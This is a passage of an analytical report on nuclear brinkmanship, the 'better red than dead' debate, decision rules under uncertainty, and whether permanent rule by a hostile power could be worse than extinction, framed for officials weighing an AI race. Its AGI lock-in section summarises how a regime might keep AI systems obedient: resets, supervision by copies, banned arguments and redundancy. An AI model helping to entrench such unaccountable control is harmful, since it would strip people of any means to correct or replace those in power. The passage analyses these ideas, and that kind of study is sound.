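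Castro's letter was meant to encourage Khrushchev to stand firm, but it may also have helped persuade him to withdraw. Unredacted's *Document Friday the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2010) considers it likely that Castro's zeal contributed to the withdrawal, and the historians James Blight, Bruce Allyn and David Welch also thought the letter had pushed Khrushchev towards it. The letter cannot have started Khrushchev's search for a settlement, because he had already written to Kennedy on 26 October, before Castro finished dictating.

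The two men also disagreed about politics. Castro did not trust the American pledge. Khrushchev did not trust it completely either, but he thought it might give Cuba a better position for a year or two, and perhaps for five or six. He believed the communists would eventually win the contest with capitalism peacefully, and he expected the Soviet economy to be in first place by 1970. He told Castro that people go to their deaths only when there is no other way out, and that communists had one. A leader who is sure of winning in the long run loses little by making a concession, since the rival's gain will be temporary. Khrushchev's forecast was badly wrong, but if he believed it, his enmity was low even without any sympathy for the United States.

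Like Mao, Khrushchev thought a war could end imperialism for good. He told Castro that the Soviet Union could destroy the imperialists if they attacked. The two leaders' texts also agree that years of peace would make the socialist countries unbeatable, as Mao had said in 1957. They differ mainly in how the leaders spoke of the dead. Mao was calm about losing half of mankind, and Khrushchev's letters show nothing similar.

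### The quarrel in public

China tried to exploit the rift between Havana and Moscow. Alekseev reported that Chinese embassy staff had urged Cubans to resist with their own forces and had gone to blood donation centres to strengthen the friendship between the two peoples. In a letter of January 1963, Khrushchev attacked unnamed socialist leaders who had demanded firmness but sent no help. He wrote that people could call imperialism "a paper tiger, or manure" without making it any weaker. "Paper tiger" was Mao's expression, and Peking Review (1958) had printed a collection of his remarks about it.

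The two parties had kept much of their argument from ordinary communists. *The Documents of the Great Debate* (2005), an Indian reprint that takes Mao's side, complains in its preface that most members of the Communist Party of India did not know of the documents before 1963. That July, the Soviet Central Committee argued in an open letter that nuclear bombs would kill workers and capitalists alike. Beijing replied that it did not want war and that Moscow was giving in to American nuclear blackmail.

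In August 1963 the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned all nuclear tests except those underground. China denounced the treaty, and Premier Zhou Enlai proposed instead that the world's leaders meet to discuss banning and destroying all nuclear weapons, according to The National Interest's *The Strange Story of Russia and China's 1960s Nuclear Weapons Break-Up*. China's refusal is weak evidence of how its leaders regarded nuclear war, because a government that dreaded such a war would have had just as much reason to reject the treaty. The terms let the signatories keep their bombs, and China was about fourteen months from testing its own.

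### Why a leader gains by seeming unafraid

A country without nuclear weapons can still try to convince a nuclear-armed opponent that nuclear threats will not work. Suppose Washington wants China to give up a territorial claim and can start a confrontation that exposes both countries to a risk of nuclear war. Washington will accept a risk of up to 30%, and China would actually back down at anything above 10%. If Washington knows this, it can create a risk of 20% and expect China to yield. If it believes China will hold out until the risk reaches 60%, the threat is no longer worth making, because Washington would have to create more risk than it is willing to accept.

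If China exaggerates the risk it would accept and Washington believes it, China avoids the crisis that could have exposed the bluff. But a Chinese leader who truly would accept a 60% risk has good reason to make the same statement, so Washington learns little from it. If Washington doubts the statement and goes ahead, China must either back down and lose credibility or run a larger risk than it wanted.

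Mao's circumstances fit this reasoning well. He had no bomb, and he wanted one partly because he thought it would protect China from "imperialist bullying", a phrase quoted in the Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations*. He complained in Moscow that some communists still believed America was strong, and he wanted to change their minds. Impressing Nehru with the same argument was useful because he dealt with both blocs.

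There is also evidence that Mao meant what he said. China had no nuclear weapons when it fought the nuclear-armed United States in Korea between 1950 and 1953, and no government does that merely to make an impression. But even a cautious government would have had a reason to fight, because American troops were advancing towards the Chinese border, and Mao eventually accepted an armistice. Khrushchev's complaint that China did nothing for Cuba in 1962 is weaker evidence of a bluff than he supposed, because China had few means of helping an island so far away.

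The two readings could both be true, since a leader who sincerely believed that his country would outlast a nuclear war would also find it useful to say so. The speech makes it plausible that Mao feared such a war less than Khrushchev did. But it is poor evidence that he would have chosen one, because he spoke only of a war that others had started and never said what he would concede to prevent it. He mentioned that the Chinese Politburo had met several times to discuss what to do if war came while China had only grenades. What he said at those meetings would be better evidence, because he had no foreigners to impress there.

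## Bertrand Russell and Sidney Hook on surrender or nuclear war

Four years before Khrushchev and Castro quarrelled over Cuba, two Western philosophers had a similar argument in print. Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher and campaigner against nuclear weapons, thought communist rule would be a lesser evil than the end of mankind. Sidney Hook, an American philosopher and committed anti-communist, thought saying so in public was dangerous. Much of their exchange in The New Leader, an American magazine, was about what the Soviet government would do, although it looks like a disagreement about values.

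### The exchange in The New Leader

Hook's article "Foreign Policy for Survival" appeared in a magazine on 7 April 1958. According to records in the Russell Archives, the magazine wrote to Russell about it three days later, and by July the debate included Russell's "Freedom to Survive" and Hook's "Bertrand Russell Retreats".

Russell held that if the only alternatives were communist domination and human extinction, communist domination was the lesser evil. He reasoned that tyrannies end and the people who outlive them can recover what they lost, while extinction is permanent. Hook replied that survival is not the highest value, and that if the West announced it was ready to surrender, both surrender and war would become more likely.

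The answer to Russell's hypothetical question depends only on whether enmity, e, is below 1, so it does little to settle how much risk of war to accept. Someone who thinks Soviet rule half as bad as extinction agrees with Russell, yet should still accept up to a 50% risk of war rather than submit, even if submitting removed all danger of war. McMahan (1986) similarly argues in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* that real policy choices are between different probabilities of Soviet domination and nuclear war, not between the two outcomes themselves.

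Neither man thought the world yet faced a choice between surrender and nuclear war. The New Republic's *Bertrand Russell on Negotiations* (1958) describes Russell's practical proposals: a summit meeting, a neutral zone in Germany and an end to the production of nuclear weapons, by Britain alone if necessary. Hook (1962) called it "patently absurd" to think the West could only fight or surrender. He expected the balance of terror to last for some time, until both sides could disarm under controls.

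| Premise | Held by | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear war could end mankind | Russell | Technical |
| Brinkmanship will sooner or later lead to war | Russell | Technical in form, political in substance |
| The balance of terror can last until controlled disarmament | Hook | Technical in form, political in substance |
| Communist rule would soften or end | Russell | Political |
| Resistance would be hopeless under a communist nuclear monopoly | Hook | Political |
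| Announcing a readiness to yield makes surrender and war likelier | Hook | Political |
| A tyranny that passes is a lesser evil than extinction | Russell | Evaluative |
| Survival is not the highest value | Hook | Evaluative |

The likelihood of war depended on decisions in Moscow and Washington, but it counts as technical here because it supplies the value of r. Only the last two premises are about values, and a person can hold both, believing that some things matter more than survival and also that a temporary tyranny would be better than extinction.

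### The two slogans

In English, "better dead than red" is older than "better red than dead". The Nation printed it in 1930 as a joke about a Tennessee businessman who made his workers pray each morning to keep dangerous ideas out of his factories. The magazine suggested it as an epitaph for any of them who starved. The slogan became popular in the United States during the 1950s. A German version, *lieber tot als rot*, circulated under the Nazis, but nobody has shown that the English slogan came from it.

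The phrase "better red than dead" was already familiar by August 1958, when the Oakland Tribune declared that it had lost whatever appeal it once had. Many people credit it to Russell, but in *Has Man a Future?* (1961) he attributed it to "West German friends of peace". The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, which he helped found, adopted the phrase.

Both slogans leave out the probabilities and don't specify who would be dead or red. McMahan points out that a person who says "better dead than red" may be expressing only a personal preference, whereas a nuclear war would also kill people who would rather live under Soviet rule, including people in countries that took no part in the war. He also argues from liberty that people who preferred death could still choose it under Soviet domination, while a nuclear war would give no choice to those who wanted to live. The survivors of a war might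 not be free either, since any government able to keep order among the ruins would probably be authoritarian.

McMahan's argument works against someone who considers only the preferences of people now living, but not against someone who thinks that a free society is valuable in itself, or that later generations would suffer under a regime they had no chance to refuse.

The German philosopher Karl Jaspers took the second of these concerns seriously without adopting either slogan. In his 1958 book on the atom bomb and the future of mankind, he treated the bomb and totalitarian rule as comparable threats, because the bomb could destroy life itself and total rule could destroy what makes life worth living. He thought people might be right, in an extreme case, to risk mankind's existence for freedom. But he would not settle the matter in advance by calculation, and he hoped a moral change, beginning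 with individuals, would spare governments the choice. On the scale of this report, Jaspers gave totalitarian rule an enmity close to 1. Whether a Soviet victory would bring total rule everywhere, and for how long, was still a political question.

### Russell's earlier preference for war

Russell had once preferred war. *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy*, by the American philosopher Douglas Lackey (1984), quotes an October 1945 article in which Russell said he would "prefer all the chaos of war conducted by means of atomic bombs" to world rule by a government as evil as the Nazis. He wanted the Western powers to make the Soviet Union join a confederation of nations, by war if it refused. In January 1948 he wrote that the Soviet government would very probably give way if the rest of the world threatened war over the control of atomic energy. If it did not, he thought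 the war might be short enough to avoid "utter ruin", because only one side would have atomic bombs.

These statements are consistent with what he wrote in 1958, because the catastrophe at stake had changed. Suppose Russell always counted Soviet domination as a loss of 30. If he counted a short, one-sided war as a loss of 20, his enmity in 1948 was 30/20, or 1.5, and war was the better outcome. If he counted extinction as a loss of 1,000, his enmity in 1958 was 30/1,000, or 0.03. Mao's enmity was high because he thought nuclear war was survivable, and Russell's fell when he came to believe that a war with hydrogen bombs might not be. In a 1959 interview, Russell said that he would have used atomic bombs on the Russians if they had not given way, and explained that those weapons were not nearly as bad as modern ones.

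Russell's view of the two governments had also changed. Lackey traces the 1945 article to reports of Soviet brutality in eastern Germany and Poland, and says Russell condemned both sides evenly from 1949 to 1962. Stalin had died in 1953. So Russell may have come to see Soviet rule as less terrible while he was coming to see war as more terrible.

The case for war in 1948 also rested on a serious factual mistake. Lackey reports that the United States had only thirteen atomic bombs in 1947 and no more than fifty in 1948. When its bomber command practised a night raid on Dayton, Ohio, that year, not one aircraft completed its mission as planned. He argues that an attack would have killed great numbers of Russians and that the Red Army would then have occupied Western Europe, the kind of outcome Russell had wanted to prevent. The size of the stockpile was secret, but Lackey thinks Russell should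 have known how little he knew about it.

### The effect of saying that one would yield

Hook's warning about public declarations does not depend on how bad Soviet rule would be. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), the philosopher Gregory Kavka observes that deterrence works entirely through what the opponent believes about retaliation. A small country can deter a large one if it is disposed to resist any invasion, even when resistance would be suicidal. If its citizens convince the larger country that they would sensibly surrender, invasion becomes attractive.

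A simple calculation shows how war and surrender could both become more likely. Suppose Soviet leaders count a successful ultimatum as a gain of 1 and a nuclear war as a loss of 9. An ultimatum is then worth sending only if they think the chance that the West will fight is below 10%. If they think it is 15%, they send no ultimatum, and neither surrender nor war follows. If a public debate in the West then correctly convinces them that the chance is only 5%, they send one. The probability of surrender rises from zero to 95%, and the probability of war rises from zero to 5%.

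War becomes likelier in this example only because the West might still fight. If everyone were certain it would surrender, the chance of war would stay at zero and only surrender would become more likely. But a democracy can hardly guarantee this, since a later government may refuse, in a crisis, to do what an earlier one promised. Hook's premise is therefore plausible if the declaration is only half believed. The premise also assumes that Soviet leaders wanted to send ultimatums and that fear of war stopped them. Hook did not believe that the Kremlin feared Western aggression nearly as much as the West feared Soviet aggression. If he was wrong, a Western declaration might have calmed the Soviet leaders instead of tempting them.

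Russell's best-known contribution to strategy shows the danger of trying to look determined. In *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* (1959), he compared the Cold War to "Chicken", in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves is disgraced. He expected that the leaders of both sides would eventually dread losing face more than nuclear annihilation, and then neither would swerve. Lackey found no earlier use of the comparison in the major works on nuclear strategy. He explains that it gave Russell little comfort because a driver who can see that his opponent is too sensible to crash has every reason to keep going.

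In Chicken, a crash is the worst outcome for both drivers, which corresponds to an enmity below 1, or "better red than dead". If enmity is above 1, or "better dead than red", giving way alone is worse than war, and standing firm is best whatever the other side does. The contest is then a prisoner's dilemma, provided that both sides would prefer a compromise to a war. A government that would rather be red than dead gains by persuading its rival of the opposite, and Mao stood to gain in the same way by seeming unafraid.

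Russell could have answered Hook by keeping his view secret. On Hook's account, the West's readiness to yield was what strategists call an information hazard, a truth that does harm when people learn it. But governments that hide such a readiness prevent their citizens from debating a policy that might kill them. Concealment may also fail. Kavka imagines a nation that expects spies or leaks to expose any bluff, so it can deter an attack only by truly intending to retaliate. He thinks retaliation would be wrong even though it would punish the attacking leaders and keep them from dominating the postwar world, because it would kill many millions of innocent people and might destroy the human race. He concludes that such a nation may be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. He also thinks few real situations fit this description exactly, since bluffing usually has a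 fair chance of working.

### Kavka's principle and Lackey's expected values

Nobody, including Russell and Hook, had reliable figures for the chance of war or of Soviet domination. In 1980 Kavka proposed a rule for such cases, the disaster avoidance principle. It applies when people cannot reliably estimate the probabilities or the harms but can still tell which disaster is worse and which is more likely. If every option risks disaster, the rule is to choose the one with the lowest total chance of disaster, even if the disaster it risks is a worse one. Kavka thought that nuclear war would be worse than Soviet domination, but that deterrence was less likely to lead to war than disarmament was to lead to domination. His rule therefore permitted deterrence.

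Lackey instead multiplied each harm by its probability. According to Sterba, another philosopher who wrote on deterrence, Lackey supported unilateral nuclear disarmament partly because of how the expected consequences compared. Lackey calculated that deterrence could be justified only if it made nuclear war fifteen times less likely than disarmament would, and he did not believe it did. The figure implies that he thought a war between two armed sides would be about fifteen times as bad as an attack on a country that could not strike back.

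The two methods can lead to opposite choices from the same figures. In the example below, nuclear war counts as a loss of 1 and Soviet domination as a loss of 0.2.

| Policy | Chance of nuclear war | Chance of Soviet domination | Total chance of disaster | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the deterrent | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| Disarm | 2% | 30% | 32% | 0.08 |

The expected loss from disarming is 0.02 plus 30% of 0.2, or 0.08, so disarming is the better choice by Lackey's method. Keeping the deterrent is better by Kavka's principle, because 10% is lower than 32%.

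Ruth and Karl, the officials with enmities of 0.1 and 0.3, would disagree if they used expected values. Disarming has an expected loss of 0.05 for Ruth and 0.11 for Karl, so she would disarm and he would not. Expected value favors keeping the deterrent when enmity is above about 0.27. Under Kavka's principle both would keep the deterrent, because the principle does not depend on how much worse one disaster is than the other. Two people who disagree about values could therefore agree on a policy if they agreed which policy was less likely to end in disaster.

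But they must first agree that both outcomes are disasters, and Ruth might not. If she thinks Soviet domination is only a tenth as bad as nuclear war, she has good reason to object to a rule that gives a 30% chance of one the same weight as a 30% chance of the other. Kavka's principle is most persuasive when neither disaster is much worse than the other, so people who disagree about how bad the outcomes are may still disagree about whether to use it.

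Other rules for uncertain probabilities do not consistently support either man. Stefánsson, in *Catastrophic Risk*, describes one that favours the option whose worst expected result, across all plausible sets of probabilities, is least bad. If the chance of war under deterrence could be anything from 5% to 20%, and the other figures stay the same, the worst expected loss is 0.20 with the deterrent and 0.08 without it, so this rule favours disarmament. A simpler rule, maximin, ranks options only by their worst possible outcome. Here that is nuclear war in both cases, so maximin favours neither option. If disarmament removed every chance of war, maximin would favour it even if Soviet domination were certain to follow.

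Lackey defended his position in *Disarmament Revisited* (1983), a reply to Kavka and the political scientist Russell Hardin. Kavka discusses another of Lackey's arguments, that the more terrible the retaliation, the surer a government must be that it will never have to carry it out. On this view, a nuclear threat is acceptable only if it is "nearly certain" to work. Kavka replies that the acceptable risk also depends on how bad the deterred offence would be, so less than near certainty might be enough. In the terms used here, Kavka adds enmity back to a standard that Lackey had based only on the catastrophe.

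Kavka's principle also depends on his claim that disarmament would raise the total chance of disaster. McMahan disputed this, arguing that deterrence made war fairly likely even within thirty years because false alarms were frequent, other countries were acquiring nuclear weapons, and each side was building missiles accurate enough to destroy the other's missiles before they could be launched. He thought that replacing the American deterrent with a non-nuclear defence might raise the chance of Soviet domination by less than it lowered the chance of war. If so, disarmament would be the better choice under Kavka's principle. Suppose disarming cut the risk of war from 10% to 2% but created a 5% risk of domination. The total chance of disaster would fall from 10% to 7%, and disarming would be the better choice under both methods.

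### The collapse of Soviet rule, 1989 to 1991

Communist governments across Eastern Europe fell in 1989, and the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, thirty-three years after the exchange in The New Leader. Russell had argued that tyrannies pass, and a nuclear-armed one had now softened and then ended without a nuclear war. Millions of people who had lived under it were alive to enjoy the change. Anyone who had thought that communist rule, once established, could never end had reason to think this less likely, and so to feel less enmity.

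The collapse does not show that the West could have yielded safely, because it did not yield. Hook had expected the balance of terror to hold, and it did, but that is only modest evidence that the balance was safe. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% in each of the forty years after the first Soviet bomb test in 1949, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for the whole period would still have been about 67%.

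Russell's premise was about a communist government that had won worldwide, which the Soviet Union never did. Soviet citizens could compare their lives with life in richer and freer countries, and their leaders had to compete with those countries. Hook had argued in 1962 that a victorious communist government would face no such pressure. Resistance movements under Hitler could look to countries that were still free or still fighting him, but no such countries would remain after a worldwide communist victory. A government with the only nuclear weapons could threaten to destroy any community that sheltered the resistance.

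The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev began his reforms partly because his country was falling behind its rivals, and in 1989 he declined to send troops to save the governments of Eastern Europe. A leader without rivals would have had less reason to reform, though perhaps also less fear of the consequences. That June, the Chinese government sent its army against protesters in Beijing, and the Communist Party kept power. So even with rivals, a communist government's survival depended partly on whether its leaders were willing to use force.

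## Whether permanent rule by a hostile power could be worse than extinction

Russell thought communist rule would be a lesser evil than extinction because he expected tyrannies to end. Someone who expects a rival's rule to last forever cannot use that argument, and may conclude that the rival's victory would be at least as bad as extinction. This view combines a forecast that the rule would be permanent with a judgement about how bad permanent rule would be, and a person can accept either one without the other.

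### Caplan on why totalitarian states ended

The economist Bryan Caplan examined the forecast in "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). He uses "totalitarian" for governments like Stalin's, Hitler's and Mao's, which tried to remake human nature through terror. They killed more than 100 million civilians, but the main ones did not last long. Caplan asked whether they were bound to be short-lived or the world had been lucky.

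Caplan thought it was mostly luck that past totalitarian regimes did not last longer. Hitler had no serious opponents at home and lost power only because he lost a war. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their successors relaxed the terror. Khrushchev killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping let Chinese farming become private in practice. Caplan denied that economic failure had forced these changes, because communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions. The new leaders were just unwilling to keep accepting that failure. A totalitarian regime therefore lasts only if each generation of leaders is as committed as the one before.

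Caplan argued that committed regimes promoted doubters because free countries existed next to them. People in those countries were visibly richer and happier, and senior party officials were the most likely to see this. A regime could shut the world out, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it could not borrow foreign ideas and would slowly become too weak to defend itself. A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma, because its officials would have nothing to compare it with and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Caplan thought that a world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's *1984*, would also be more stable than the twentieth-century regimes were.

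When he summarised the chapter for Econlib (2005), he warned of technology that solves the succession problem and of movement towards world government. He did not expect better surveillance of the public to make much difference, since these regimes already controlled ordinary dissidents by jailing a few thousand a year. The threat to them came from secret sceptics inside the party. Brain scans or genetic tests might identify such people, and drugs that prevent ageing might keep the founder in charge.

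Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within 1,000 years and last for at least 1,000 years. He also said how various conditions would change that estimate.

| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| No further information | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, left to parents | 3% |
| The same screening under extensive government regulation | 10% |
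| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |

The number of countries changes the estimate 250-fold, and control over genetic screening changes it about threefold. Caplan admitted that the figures involved guesswork.

None of them is the chance that a particular rival's victory would be permanent. Caplan expected any world government to begin as a democracy, so his 25% includes the chance that it later decays. A victorious totalitarian state would already be totalitarian, which suggests a higher figure. But Caplan doubted that one country could conquer the world through technology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested in a 2006 paper that a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might make this possible, and Caplan answered that modern communications would very probably prevent the first country from keeping its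 monopoly for long enough. The 80,000 Hours interviewer also introduced him as a sceptic about extreme, rapid change from AI. Applying his 25% to a race for AGI therefore means applying it to a situation he considered highly implausible.

### How AGI could preserve a regime's goals

Past regimes depended on people, who die, have doubts and disobey. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI could replace those people. Assuming AI that performs every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, they argue that a very long-lived regime would be feasible. They say much less about how likely anyone is to build one.

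The regime would have to preserve its goals without distortion. A written constitution is not enough, because it will not cover every case and its founders will not be alive to explain what they wanted. An AI system that had studied the founders closely could answer for them, and so could a whole-brain emulation, which is a working digital copy of a founder's brain. Computers can protect this data from corruption by comparing several copies and using the version that most of them share. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of corrupting some item, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time with three copies and about 0.001% with five. Storing the copies far apart keeps a single fire or earthquake from destroying them all.

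The regime would also need AI systems that kept pursuing those goals. Making AI systems do what their makers intend is called the alignment problem, and Finnveden and colleagues accept that nobody has solved it. They think a dominant regime would face an easier version than a company racing its competitors does, because systems no more capable than people would be good enough. They also expect that, without competitors, the regime could use very slow and expensive methods of checking those systems.

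AI systems might still change their goals as they learned about the world. The regime could often reset them to a tested state and have less experienced copies supervise the more experienced ones. For an important decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original judge, brief each one differently and let them confer. If an argument kept changing the systems' views, the regime could ban it. In the extreme case, the regime could halt philosophy and technological progress.

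Finally, the regime would have to survive disasters and enemies. The worst natural disasters threaten humanity mainly by filling the sky with dust for a few years, and AI systems could keep running through that on energy sources other than the sun. If the regime had uncontested military and economic power, its machines could far outnumber its opponents. It would then need only enough surveillance to stop people from making weapons of mass destruction, building a competing power or leaving to settle in space.

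Finnveden and colleagues find the arguments about storage and defence solid but are less certain of the argument about lasting obedience. They think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, barring an encounter with aliens. They are especially confident that stability could last for millions of years on Earth, because a regime content to stagnate could avoid most causes of change.

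They also argue that if the world has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will eventually enter one. At 0.1% a year, the chance of doing so within 1,000 years is about 63%. The stable state need not be a tyranny, since the same methods could entrench human rights or democratic voting.

A rival that cannot control its AI systems cannot use them to build a permanent regime. Its project would end in loss of control, which is already part of q, the rival's accident risk. Enmity measures only how bad the rival's safe victory would be, so an official who has included alignment failure in q should not count it again as a reason for lower enmity.

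### What could still bring the regime down

Most dictators depend on soldiers and police who could turn against them. Finnveden and colleagues argue that obedient machines would remove this danger, and that a popular uprising would fail against a sufficiently powerful regime. But this argument applies only once the machines are in place. While they are being installed, the people with access to them could overthrow the ruler. Even then, the population might not be freed, because the plotters would control the same machines.

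The ruler might also choose to soften the regime later. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that almost nobody may want to create an institution they could not later change, and a ruler who can change the regime can also soften it. Preventing old age would not guarantee stability either, although Caplan believed that Stalin and Mao might still be in power if medicine could have kept them in peak condition. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, who found that without ageing the average dictator would rule for only four more years, evidently because most dictators lose power for other reasons.

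Rivals are a larger problem for anyone who applies the argument to an AI race. Finnveden and colleagues condition their claim about millions of years on a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreeing to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. A country that reached AGI first might have far less support. If the loser kept its nuclear weapons, its economy and an AI programme a year behind the winner's, the winner's officials could still compare their country with a freer one, and the winner would still have to compete with it.

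Technical failure is also possible. A majority vote corrects errors only when the copies fail independently. Copies of the same AI system share its design faults, so an input that misleads one may mislead them all, and the vote would then confirm the mistake. Giving the copies different backgrounds, as Finnveden and colleagues suggest, would reduce this problem but not remove it. Totalitarian governments are also slow to notice disasters because people are afraid to report bad news. AI advisers might not have this problem, but a ruler could still ignore them, as Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade.

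*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists war, resistance and failed succession as the typical causes of the fall of totalitarian states. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a world regime run by machines might face none of these. No such regime has ever existed, so the historical record can't refute them. The record also contains few independent cases of totalitarian rule, and Caplan counted the whole Soviet bloc as roughly one. But the lack of counterexamples is not evidence that permanence is likely, and even a small yearly risk of collapse makes it unlikely. A regime with a 0.1% chance of ending each year would have an even chance of being gone within 700 years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, its yearly chance of ending would have to be about seven in ten million.

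### Why Bostrom and Ord class dystopia with extinction

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defined existential risks as threats that could cause our extinction or destroy the potential of intelligent life that began on Earth, and listed a repressive totalitarian world regime among them. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) counts three kinds of existential catastrophe: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia. In each case humanity loses nearly all the good futures it might have had. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, rejects a simpler definition that counts only extinction.

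The philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) roughly calculates that there would be 100 trillion future lives if humanity lasted another million years with a population of 8 billion and lifespans of 80 years. Extinction would prevent all of these lives, while a permanent tyranny would allow many of them but might make them all unfree.

Extinction and permanent tyranny can both be existential catastrophes without being equally bad. Suppose a free future is worth 100 and extinction 0. Ord describes the dystopia as having "little or no value", which places it near 0 but leaves open whether it is above or below. A regime worth 5 and a regime worth −10 would both be existential catastrophes, because both fall so far short of 100. This classification is precise enough for someone deciding whether to work on preventing such catastrophes. But Ruth and Karl have to choose between a risk of extinction and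 a risk of tyranny, so they need to know whether the regime's value is above or below zero, and by how much.

The classification also depends on permanence. A thousand years of tyranny would cover about 100 billion lives, or 0.1% of Huemer's total. If life in those years were as bad as under a permanent tyranny worth −10, and people were free afterwards, the whole future would still be worth 99.89. Even if the rival were certain to impose this tyranny, enmity would be only 0.0011. Caplan's 5% is the chance of a regime that lasts at least 1,000 years, so it isn't an estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense.

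### How ethical theories rank a permanent tyranny

On the total view, the value of a future is the sum of everyone's well-being, including that of people not yet born. A permanent tyranny is worse than extinction only if the misery in it outweighs everything good in its subjects' lives. Suppose 95% of the subjects have drab but worthwhile lives and 5% live in camps. This future is worse than extinction only if each camp life is bad enough to outweigh the good in 19 of the drab lives.

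Whether a permanent regime would keep so many people in camps is a political question. Caplan argued that the twentieth-century regimes needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power. He also thought that drugs or genetic engineering might one day produce subjects who wanted to obey, making terror unnecessary. On the total view, such a regime would be better than extinction, though its value would still be far below 100 if it stopped all progress.

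Caplan wrote that "perhaps an eternity of totalitarianism would be worse than extinction". He supported this only with a passage from *1984* in which a Party official promises a world of ever more pain. A government that pursued pain for its own sake would be worse than extinction on almost any view, but nothing in Caplan's account of how totalitarianism could remain stable requires a government to do so. He also wrote for Econlib (2008) that it is absurd to deny that one more person's existence is very good, other things being equal. Anyone who agrees must count extinction as an enormous loss.

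Person-affecting views hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. People who never exist lose nothing by extinction. The simplest version considers only people alive now, so permanence hardly matters, because nearly all of them will be dead within a century. The regime is worse than extinction only if they would be better off dead than living under it. Someone who holds this view could also accept Caplan's 5% without much worry. Caplan himself, after finishing the book that contained his chapter, wrote for Econlib (2008) that nuclear war was the only threat in it that gave him pause. He was not sure that any of the others endangered his readers' lives more than air travel did.

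In a different version, there is no reason to create happy people but a strong reason not to create miserable ones. Permanence then matters a great deal. Extinction would deprive the 8 billion people now alive of perhaps 40 good years each, or 320 billion years in all. Huemer's 100 trillion lives would contain 8,000 trillion years. If more than one in 25,000 of those lives were as bad as a good life is good, the misery would outweigh what living people gained by surviving. But a free future would probably contain at least that many miserable lives, so this theory would also rank the free future below extinction. The enmity scale can't represent someone who accepts that ranking, because it assumes that one's own safe success is better than catastrophe. Such a person has no reason to race for the sake of the free future.

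Suffering-focused views give more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness. The strictest of them meet the same difficulty because they rank extinction above even the free future. Any future with people in it contains some suffering, while extinction ends suffering, apart from what it causes itself. Someone who ranks the tyranny below extinction and the free future above it must therefore give suffering a moderate weight.

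Some people value freedom for its own sake, apart from its effect on happiness, and Caplan's contented, docile subjects are the best test of their view. Even if freedom is a great good, a dead world lacks it too, so its absence alone cannot make the tyranny worse than extinction, and the subjects' happiness makes the tyranny better. To rank the tyranny below extinction, they must believe that domination is an evil in itself, large enough to outweigh everything good in the subjects' lives. Jaspers came close to this when he wrote that total rule could destroy what makes life worth living. McMahan's reply, that people who preferred death could still choose it, would have less force against a government that could breed subjects unable to want anything but life under its rule.

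### From permanence and badness to enmity

Suppose a free future is worth 100, extinction 0 and permanent tyranny −10. The value of the rival's safe victory is then between −10 and 100, depending on how likely its tyranny is to be permanent. If that chance is 10% and the world fully recovers in all other cases, the victory is worth 90% of 100 minus 10% of 10, or 89. This is 11 less than a free future, so enmity is 0.11.

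More generally, if permanence has probability p and the permanent tyranny is worth T,

e = p × (100 − T) / 100.

With T at −10, enmity is 1.1 times p, and it reaches 1 only when permanence is about 91% likely.

| Value of permanent tyranny (T) | Enmity if permanence is 10% likely | Enmity if permanence is 25% likely | Chance of permanence at which enmity reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.07 | 0.18 | Never |
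| 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 100% |
| −10 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 91% |
| −100 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 50% |
| −300 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 25% |
| −900 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 10% |

The decision depends little on whether a permanent tyranny would be slightly better or slightly worse than extinction. Changing T from 0 to −10 raises enmity from 0.10 to 0.11, while raising the chance of permanence from 10% to 25% more than doubles enmity. To reach an enmity of 1 with a 10% chance of permanence, a person must think the tyranny nine times as bad as a free future is good. That judgment may be reasonable for a world of constant torture but is hard to defend for a regime like Brezhnev's Soviet Union.

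An enmity of 0.11 still makes a risk of extinction as high as 11% acceptable if the rival's project is safe. People who want to race therefore don't need to show that the rival's rule would be worse than extinction, or even that it would probably last.

The assumption of full recovery also matters. Suppose a temporary tyranny leaves lasting damage, so that the future after it is worth 95 instead of 100. The rival's victory is then worth 84.5, and enmity rises to about 0.16. This 5-point loss raises enmity more than the change from 0 to −10 did.

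A moderate emphasis on suffering can change the result much more. Suppose the free future contains 110 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, and the tyranny 40 of happiness and 50 of suffering. If both kinds count equally, the totals are 100 and −10, as before. If suffering counts double, they are 90 and −60, and enmity reaches 1 when permanence is 60% likely. If suffering counts five times as much as happiness, the required likelihood falls to 22%, and at ten times to 2%. At eleven times, the free future is worth nothing. Two officials could therefore agree on what would follow the rival's victory, and on how much happiness and suffering it would bring, and still reach very different thresholds.

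### How good survival would be

The figure of 100 for a free future may be too high. In *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series, the philosopher William MacAskill argued that a civilisation could survive and still achieve only a small part of what was possible, for example because it never corrects its moral mistakes. He concluded that improving the future we get if we survive may matter more than making survival more likely.

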